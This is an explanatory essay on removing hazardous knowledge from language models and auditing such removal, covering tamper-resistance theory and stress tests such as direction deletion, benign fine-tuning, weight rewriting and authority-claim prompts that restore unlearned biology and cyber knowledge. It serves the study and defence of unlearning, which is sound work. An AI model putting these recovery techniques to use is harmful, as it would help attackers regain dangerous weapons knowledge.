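A developer who records the whole training run can remove this ambiguity. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of examples, random seeds and learning rates, then replayed training with the deleted examples contributing nothing. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a random 5% of examples deleted, the result matched a separately run reference bit for bit. But replay has to start before the first deleted example, so removing examples scattered through the data, as hazardous documents are likely to be, takes almost as much computation as retraining.

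### Zero mutual information

Another approach avoids choosing a reference model and asks whether any information remains. Let Z be a model's internal representation of a question and Y the correct answer. Their mutual information is

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − (lowest average loss of any predictor of Y from Z),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing Z, and the loss is cross-entropy. For four equally likely options, H(Y) is 2 bits. If I(Y; Z) = 0, no predictor of any kind can do better than guessing, which is stronger than linear guardedness. One failed probe is not enough to establish this.

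A related quantity, I(D; θ), measures how much the final weights θ depend on a particular hazardous dataset D. If a developer filters out all of D, and the remaining data and the rest of training are independent of D, then I(D; θ) is zero. But the model may still have learned general biology that makes D easier to learn later.

### Why information does not determine relearning speed

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that neither quantity can guarantee slow relearning. Tamper resistance here means how many fine-tuning steps an attacker needs. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

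1. Different weights can compute exactly the same function.
2. Rewriting a model from one such set of weights to another, in a way that can be reversed, leaves both kinds of mutual information unchanged.
3. The rewriting can change how fast fine-tuning proceeds.
4. A guarantee based only on information must therefore hold for every version, so it cannot promise more steps than the fastest version needs.

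The second premise holds because the outputs are the same and a reversible change to the weights loses no information. The third holds because gradient descent moves each weight according to how strongly it affects the loss, and that effect depends on the other weights.

One of their examples shows the difference in speed. A model outputs abx, where x is +1 or −1 and the correct answer is x. With weights (a, b) = (0, 1) or (0, 0), the output is always zero, so it carries no information about the answer. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. From (0, 1), one gradient step of size 1 leads to (1, 1), which is always right. From (0, 0), both gradients are zero and the model never learns, although an attacker could make learning possible by slightly changing either weight.

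The four steps of the argument alone do not rule out the possibility that every version of an information-free model relearns slowly. The example does, because one such model recovers in a single relearning step. Any guaranteed minimum relearning time that covers all models with zero information therefore cannot exceed one step.

This example refutes a universal guarantee but is little evidence of how fast a typical language model relearns. Relearning is easy here because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to learn to pass it on, whereas a question about which reagent a procedure requires does not contain the answer.

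### The reanalysis of Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues tested their argument on the filtered and unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote each model's weights without further training or data and without changing its initial outputs. They then fine-tuned all parameters on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions, in 293 updates, and tested the models on 100 others. They ran each condition three times, with the questions in a different order each time. The table gives the average final accuracies and the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

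| Model | Updates to reach 60% | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model erased its apparent resistance to relearning on the training questions and cut the gap on held-out questions from about 15 points to 6. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it slower to learn than the original filtered model. So relearning speed under a single attack is an unreliable measure of what filtering removed.

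Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once one accounts for how the weights are written, but their experiment does not establish this. They rewrote the filtered model to learn faster but tried only a slower version of the unfiltered one. By their own argument, each model should be judged by its fastest version, and a faster unfiltered model might restore the gap between the two. Slowing the unfiltered model is not a real defence either, since an attacker could reverse the change.

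The attack was also far shorter than the longest ones in the original study, where missing knowledge could matter more. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, and the rewriting may affect other optimisers differently. With only 100 held-out questions, the difference between 45.3% and 42.7% is too small to count as a reversal, although the difference between 150 and 225 updates appeared in all three runs. Some of the filtered model's gains may come from better guessing, because the test included the biology questions with guessable answers.

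A smaller experiment suggests that slow relearning is also weak evidence of removal. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to sort news articles, then unlearned two of the four categories. The unlearned model took 252 steps on average to recover them, while a pretrained model that had never been trained on the task took 75 to learn them. Unlearning had apparently made the model harder to train. In a single run, rewriting the unlearned model's weights cut recovery from 280 steps to 25.

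### The same information with different recovery times

Training order can also change recovery time while the information stays the same. Rosati and colleagues consider a model whose output is its single weight θ, which starts at zero. The loss for a label y is ½(θ − y)². One harmful example has a label Y of +1 or −1, and all the others have the label 0. Suppose there are 100 training steps, and each moves the weight a tenth of the way towards the current label.

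If the harmful example comes last, the final weight is 0.1Y. If it comes first, the other 99 steps shrink its effect, and the final weight is

0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ × Y ≈ 0.000003Y.

In both cases the sign of the weight reveals the label with certainty, so the mutual information is the same. An attacker now fine-tunes on the harmful example, again moving a tenth of the way at each step, until the loss is at most 0.01. Each step multiplies the loss by 0.9² = 0.81, so the number of steps is

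ln(starting loss / 0.01) / (−ln 0.81), rounded up.

| Position of the harmful example | Final weight | Starting loss | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.1Y | 0.405 | 18 |
| First | 0.000003Y | 0.500 | 19 |

The example proves that information does not determine recovery time, but the difference is only one step, because training on the harmful example last has the same effect as one step of relearning. Training a language model on many hazardous documents near the end could give an attacker a larger head start. In tests with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, recovery tended to be faster when the target material came later in training.

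An attacker in this example would not need to fine-tune, because reading the sign of the weight is enough. Adding noise much larger than 0.000003 would hide the sign when the harmful example came first. Certified methods deal with small remaining errors in this way.

### What removing information can still guarantee

Rosati and colleagues present their result as a limit on what can be certified from information alone, not as a case against filtering or unlearning. The strongest reply is that removal may still be necessary even though it does not guarantee slow relearning. If the weights still contain a hazardous fact, an attacker who does not know it may be able to extract it, as in the tests that recovered held-out facts.

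Removing the information prevents this at any relearning speed. Let θ be the released weights, B the attacker's fine-tuning data, θ′ the weights afterwards and Y a fact the attacker wants. If the randomness in fine-tuning is independent of all three, then

I(θ′; Y) ≤ I(θ, B; Y),

where the right side is what the released weights and the data reveal together. If that is zero, no amount of fine-tuning can recover the fact. Rosati and colleagues' one-step example does not conflict with this, because the attacker supplies the correct answers. The protection is weaker for facts that follow from ordinary science. It also depends on the attacker lacking the data, whereas most of the sequences missing from Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models were public.

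Information removal may help more against people who can reach a model only through its provider's interface. They cannot change the weights, so the speed of fine-tuning matters only if the provider offers it. If the model's representations carry no information about an answer for any prompt a user can send, no rewording will extract it. This condition has to hold for all such prompts, including those in other languages, though it cannot hold for prompts that supply the answer.

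Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, propose defining unlearning by what an attacker can obtain. The usual standard protects against an attacker who may have all the remaining training data, while theirs protects against one who can obtain only what the system stores. For an open-weight model, that still includes every weight.

A guarantee of slow relearning would have to bound an attacker's progress throughout fine-tuning. It would need to specify which weights the attacker can change, how large the steps can be, and whether the attacker can rewrite the model first. Rosati and colleagues add that measuring how sensitive the outputs are to the weights only at release would not be enough, because that sensitivity changes as the model learns.

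## Tests a claim of removal should pass

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model has lost a piece of knowledge, so a developer who claims to have removed it has to rely on tests. A test can show that the knowledge is still there, but a test that finds nothing is only as convincing as it was thorough. How thorough it needs to be depends on what people will be able to do to the model.

### Three kinds of access

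Someone who uses a model through a chat window or an API can only send it text. The provider can limit the number of queries, watch for abuse and fix leaks it finds. Suppressing the dangerous knowledge can be enough here, so the tests for this kind of access consist of prompts.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing the weights. The provider can cap the number of training steps and screen the data, but harmless data can undo unlearning too. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small 2026 project, fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. The RMU version's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%. A filter for biology data would have passed all of those problems. The provider therefore has to test the fine-tuned model again before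 the customer can use it.

Anyone who holds the weights can do all this without oversight. They can also delete directions, round or rewrite the weights, and compare the model with the original version, if that version is public. The developer of an open-weight model has to plan for the strongest of these attacks and for some that nobody has invented yet.

### Changing the questions

The easiest test is to ask for the same facts in other ways. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that WMDP's multiple-choice questions may not show what an unlearned model writes in free text.

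Even a small change in a test's format can affect the result. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested public models that had been trained to unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity material, and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge. The details here come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of this may be because the correct answers sound more plausible, and running the same test on a model that never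 learned the subject would show how much.

A test also has to cover enough of the facts. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, checked this for MUSE, a benchmark on forgetting news articles and books. They converted the text into a graph in which each fact links two entities, such as Harry Potter and the school he attends. This gave 24,763 facts for the news and 41,123 for the books. They estimated that the benchmark's questions covered 0.8% of the news facts and 7.1% of the book facts.

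About a third of the facts to be forgotten also appeared in the retain set, so a model was allowed to retain them. When Jiang and colleagues left those facts in the test, the average overlap with the correct answers rose from 19.7% to 26.1%. An auditor who doesn't remove them will mistake some permitted knowledge for failed unlearning. The same graph could help a developer list which facts about a pathogen are already in the retain set's ordinary biology.

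Changing the format or language of the test questions is the most direct way to detect knowledge that a model encodes differently in different contexts. But each test covers only the format it uses, and a good block can hide knowledge in every format.

### The Microsoft stress test

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests unlearning and reports an attack success rate of up to 84.3%. Microsoft Research publicised the work in November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The rate is the share of responses that another language model, acting as judge, scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer they revealed. It is not the share of forgotten facts that were recovered.

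Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's invented authors, then used four methods in turn to make it forget two of them. A second model wrote attack prompts for the 40 questions about those authors and revised the ones that failed. The prompts used eight styles of attack, four of which appear in the table. The AltPO method rewards plausible alternative answers.

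| Style of attack | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority or research need | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Direct request | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Completing a text | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of all eight | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The model scored 87.5% before unlearning, so none of the methods gave much protection. Some answers were also too specific to be guesses. After AltPO, the model reproduced word for word the sentence saying that one of the authors had won the Prix Goncourt.

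Other successes are less convincing. In the paper's main example, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Anyone could guess that from the surname. Another question is only about the author's gender. Gupta and colleagues report no attack success rate for a model that never saw these authors, so the share of lucky guesses is unknown. The judge also made mistakes. One author's parents were a florist and a game developer, but an answer that called them an architect and a journalist scored 0.739. A person checked ten responses and found that the judge was right about seven.

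The contrast with the standard metrics is also less dramatic than it looks. The 84.3% is the result for RMU, which did worst of the four on Forget Quality, the main standard metric. That metric compares the unlearned model statistically with one trained without the two authors, and does not count how many questions a model answers. Direct requests succeeded about 80% of the time, so much of the gap probably reflects this difference in measurement and not how clever the attacks were.

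Leakage scores for the same attack and question correlated only weakly between removal methods, with coefficients from −0.02 to 0.29. If the model had stored some facts in more places than others, those facts should have leaked under every method. Instead, which facts leaked seems to have depended more on the method than on the fact, though noise in the judge's scores would also weaken the correlations.

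Translating the questions into seven languages revealed much less. Only 2.95% of responses counted as leaks, ranging from 10% in German to none in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This is weak evidence that other languages are safe. Gupta and colleagues asked plain questions in these languages, without the attack prompts, and detected leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, using a threshold they had not checked against human judgement. The model had also learned the facts through brief fine-tuning in English, whereas it would have learned real science from text in many languages.

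### Asking many times, and attacks that supply the answer

A model may give the correct answer only rarely. If its probability is p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing the correct answer, the chance of getting it at least once is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. Repeated sampling can therefore find a weak copy of the knowledge that a block usually suppresses. But if the answer is a year in the twentieth century, random guessing among those years also has a 1% chance of being right on each attempt. Sampling reveals knowledge only if the correct answer appears more often than it would by random guessing, or if the attacker can recognise it.

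A stronger attack uses soft tokens, which are input vectors optimised directly, without having to correspond to any words. Soft tokens are a poor tool for auditing because the optimiser needs the correct answer as its target and can put that answer into the vectors. Ten soft tokens of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, hold about 655,000 bits, while the answers to 150 four-option questions need only 300. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the general problem that an evaluation may add information to the model it is testing. As with fine-tuning, the remedy is to optimise the vectors on some facts and test them on others.

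### Reading the activations

An auditor with access to the weights can train probes on the activations at every layer. A linear probe detects a concept that is still readable along some direction after a small edit, even if the output no longer reveals it. *Suppression is not Deletion*, which proposes six kinds of test for models that write code, found that linear probes could still distinguish outdated library functions from current ones after unlearning. Nonlinear probes can also find a concept stored as a combination of features. Neither kind detects a fact stored only in the weights of later layers, and both may detect a topic even if the model has no knowledge about it.

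Testing many layers also creates false alarms. Rupa and Andy reverse the answers of any probe that is usually wrong. When they did this for Pythia-70M and took the best of several layers, the 95th percentile of accuracy for probes trained on shuffled labels was 92.9%, so an accuracy of 90% would not have been evidence of stored knowledge. They also ran their memorisation test on a network with random weights, which gave a signal of 0.188, more than half of the trained model's 0.323.

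### Deleting more directions

If an edited model still answers some questions, a developer can delete more directions and see whether the score falls again. A fall would suggest that the first edit missed part of the knowledge, provided that deleting random directions lowers the score less. Once the score is at chance, it cannot fall further, so this test cannot detect dormant copies.

A more useful test is to delete whatever the unlearning added. The auditor runs hazardous text through the original and unlearned models, takes the average difference between their activations, and projects out that direction. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, this raised the RMU version's accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% without changing its MMLU score. Deleting the refusal direction from a variant of RMU cut refusals from 98% to zero but did not restore any biology knowledge, so an auditor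 who tried only to make the model more willing to answer would have missed the knowledge.

Shone and Dunlap obtained similar results with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. According to 新智元, removing the single direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several other models, they brought back some of the correct answers by restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR appeared to let the model work out the answer and then suppress it shortly before the output. The methods that did best on the standard test appeared instead to disrupt the model's computation whenever the text was about cybersecurity.

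These experiments found intact knowledge behind small blocks, and their results can be explained without spare copies. They also suggest adding a prompt test that uses everyday words, which might avoid a block that responds to cybersecurity vocabulary.

Switching off neurons one at a time is a weaker way to search. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that holds for hazardous facts, a direction found at one layer is worth deleting at the others too.

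### Fine-tuning and what each test can find

Held-out relearning is the best general test for stored facts. It involves fine-tuning the model on some of the supposedly removed facts and checking whether the others return. The test detects dormant knowledge of any form if the same mechanism suppresses both sets of facts. It may miss facts suppressed by separate mechanisms, as it did with layered unlearning.

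Full fine-tuning on hazardous material measures what a well-supplied attacker could obtain, rather than whether the knowledge was removed. A developer can therefore pass the test for removal and fail this one, which is the test that matters for a decision to publish weights. In 2025, OpenAI maliciously fine-tuned its own open-weight models to estimate the worst that others could do with them.

| Test | Redundancy it can detect | What it misses |
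|---|---|---|
| Other formats and languages | Separate encodings in different contexts | Knowledge blocked in every context tested |
| Repeated sampling | Weak copies that sometimes reach the output | Copies behind a strong block |
| Linear probes at every layer | Copies of a concept left along other directions or in other layers | Nonlinear encodings, and facts held only in weights |
| Nonlinear probes at every layer | The same, and concepts stored as combinations of features | Facts held only in weights |
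| Deleting further directions | Copies that still affect the answer, or knowledge behind a small block | Dormant copies, and blocks spread over many directions |
| Held-out relearning | Dormant copies that share a block with the relearned facts | Copies behind separate blocks |
| Full fine-tuning within a budget | Anything that speeds up recovery, including inference from benign facts | The difference between remembering and learning |

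The table has no separate row for duplicate neurons because they matter only if the edit deleted neurons individually. In that case, a linear probe would usually find the remaining duplicates.

### How many questions a test needs

A score at chance leaves room for some knowledge. If a model guesses on n four-option questions, the 95% interval around 25% extends in each direction by about

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / n).

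With 150 four-choice questions, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 25% is 6.9 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could be up to about 32%. If the model retains a share k of the answers and picks at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75k, which reaches 32% when k is about 9%. A score of 25% therefore doesn't rule out that the model retains 9% of the answers. Narrowing the interval to one point either way takes about 7,200 questions. Xiao and colleagues' held-out cybersecurity test had about 40, which gives an interval of 13 points either way.

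A test needs fewer questions if they are open-ended rather than multiple-choice, because a guess is rarely right. If a model answers none of 150 open-ended questions correctly, its true rate of correct answers is below 2% with 95% confidence. However, open-ended answers are harder to grade, as the Microsoft test illustrates.

### What official texts ask for

Official texts describe the goal of removal more clearly than they describe how to test for it. The 2024 interim report on the safety of advanced AI set the goal that hazardous behaviour should stay absent after small amounts of fine-tuning, but did not specify how many steps or examples count as small.

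European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased. As Ren and colleagues explain, an organisation that has made such data public must also take reasonable technical steps to inform others who process it. Informing them would not retrieve weights they had already downloaded, and the rule does not cover knowledge of weapons. Rupa and Andy point to accountability frameworks that require evidence an auditor can examine. The brief statements about data filtering released with most models would not meet that standard.

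### Test the model at the size to be released

A developer should run the final tests on the model that people will receive, including any compressed version, rather than on a smaller related model. Results from Krishnan and colleagues, and from Rathi and Radford on RMU, suggest that unlearning can be less thorough or easier to undo in larger models, so tests on a small model may overstate how well the removal worked.

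These tests would cost a developer a modest amount. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the model's training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length costs about $50, so a hundred runs would cost about $5,000. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the cost would be roughly ten times as high. The developer can also search for good attacks on a small model and run only the best ones at full size, but would then miss any attack that works only on large models.

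For outside auditors the objection has more force, and many would need computing power from the developer or a public body.

### Take the worst result over several attacks

An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so an average over attacks understates the risk. The table shows how much the choice of attack matters for the six unlearned Llama models. It gives the share of the lost accuracy on WMDP's biology questions that each of two attacks restored. IDK-AP trains a model to say that it does not know.

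| Unlearning method | Deleting one direction | Fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57% | 92% |
| Variant of RMU | 61% | 61% |
| NPO | 64% | 48% |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 14% |

RMU looks more robust than NPO under the first attack alone, but much less robust under the second alone. Small changes to an attack, such as relearning from ordinary text instead of questions or rewriting the weights before fine-tuning, can also reverse a conclusion. Evaluators should therefore run each attack at several learning rates and with several kinds of data.

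No list of attacks is complete, and a developer might choose weak ones. Outside testers can reduce that risk, as can committing to the list before seeing any results. The highest score from many attacks is also partly luck. If ten independent attacks on 150 four-choice questions all leave a model guessing, the highest of the ten scores will still average about 30%, above the 25% expected from guessing. The auditor should use one set of questions to choose the strongest attack, then report that attack's score on a fresh set.

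When scores rise, a test should also check whether the knowledge has returned. After the direction was deleted from the RMU model and its variant, only 40–47% of the sampled newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. The rest contradicted themselves or gave no support, but these models had the same problem with answers that had been correct all along.

### Compare with a model that never saw the data

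Without this comparison, guesses, inference and newly learned facts all look like recovered knowledge. Examples include the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti and the signal from Rupa and Andy's untrained network. The project with the Llama models also shows the problem. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised the biology score of the model unlearned by gradient difference from 26.4% to 54.1%, but it also raised the model's MMLU score from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged the model's general abilities, and fine-tuning had repaired them.

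Most developers could not afford to train a second frontier model without the hazardous data. A smaller model from the same family, trained on filtered data, is a partial substitute. It can show which questions are guessable, but not how well a larger model would infer the answers.

A cheaper control is possible if the developer plans it before training. The developer invents pairs of harmless facts, such as details of fictitious microbes, and randomly picks one fact from each pair to include in the training data. The developer later applies unlearning to the included facts along with the real hazardous material. If an attack then recovers the included facts more often than the ones left out, some of the information was still in the weights. Both sets of facts are tested on the same model, so differences in size or general ability cannot explain the result.

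For this control, the invented facts must appear about as often as the real ones, and in equally varied documents, or unlearning may remove them more easily. The developer also cannot add them to a model that is already trained. For such a model, the developer could instead use real findings of the same kind published after the training data ended, although those may be harder or easier to guess.

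### Report recovery against budget

A single score after an attack depends on when the attack stopped. Suppose model A's accuracy rises from 25% to 40% within ten steps of fine-tuning and then stays there, while model B's stays at 25% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 60%. Removal would look more successful in B after 100 steps, but in A after 2,000. A developer should therefore publish the whole curve of accuracy against attack budget, alongside the curves for the original model and the control.

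For an attacker who can only send prompts, the budget is the number of queries. For fine-tuning, it includes the number of examples, the number of training steps, the amount of computation, and the attacker's access to hazardous documents or the original model. Deleting the direction that unlearning added takes almost no computation but requires the original model, so a budget that counted only computation would make this attack look easy even for someone without that model.

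A claim in this form might be that no attack within 10,000 steps, using only public text, recovered more than three points above the control. This is narrower than "the knowledge is gone", but other people can check it.

Developers who object that these curves would guide attackers can publish the budgets and scores, and give the hazardous data and exact settings only to auditors, in confidence. Deciding how large a budget to test is harder. The provider of a model behind an interface can start with the limits it enforces and revise them later. Such revision is impossible once the weights are published, so the tested budget has to exceed what a plausible attacker can afford today by a margin that allows for cheaper computing and better attacks.
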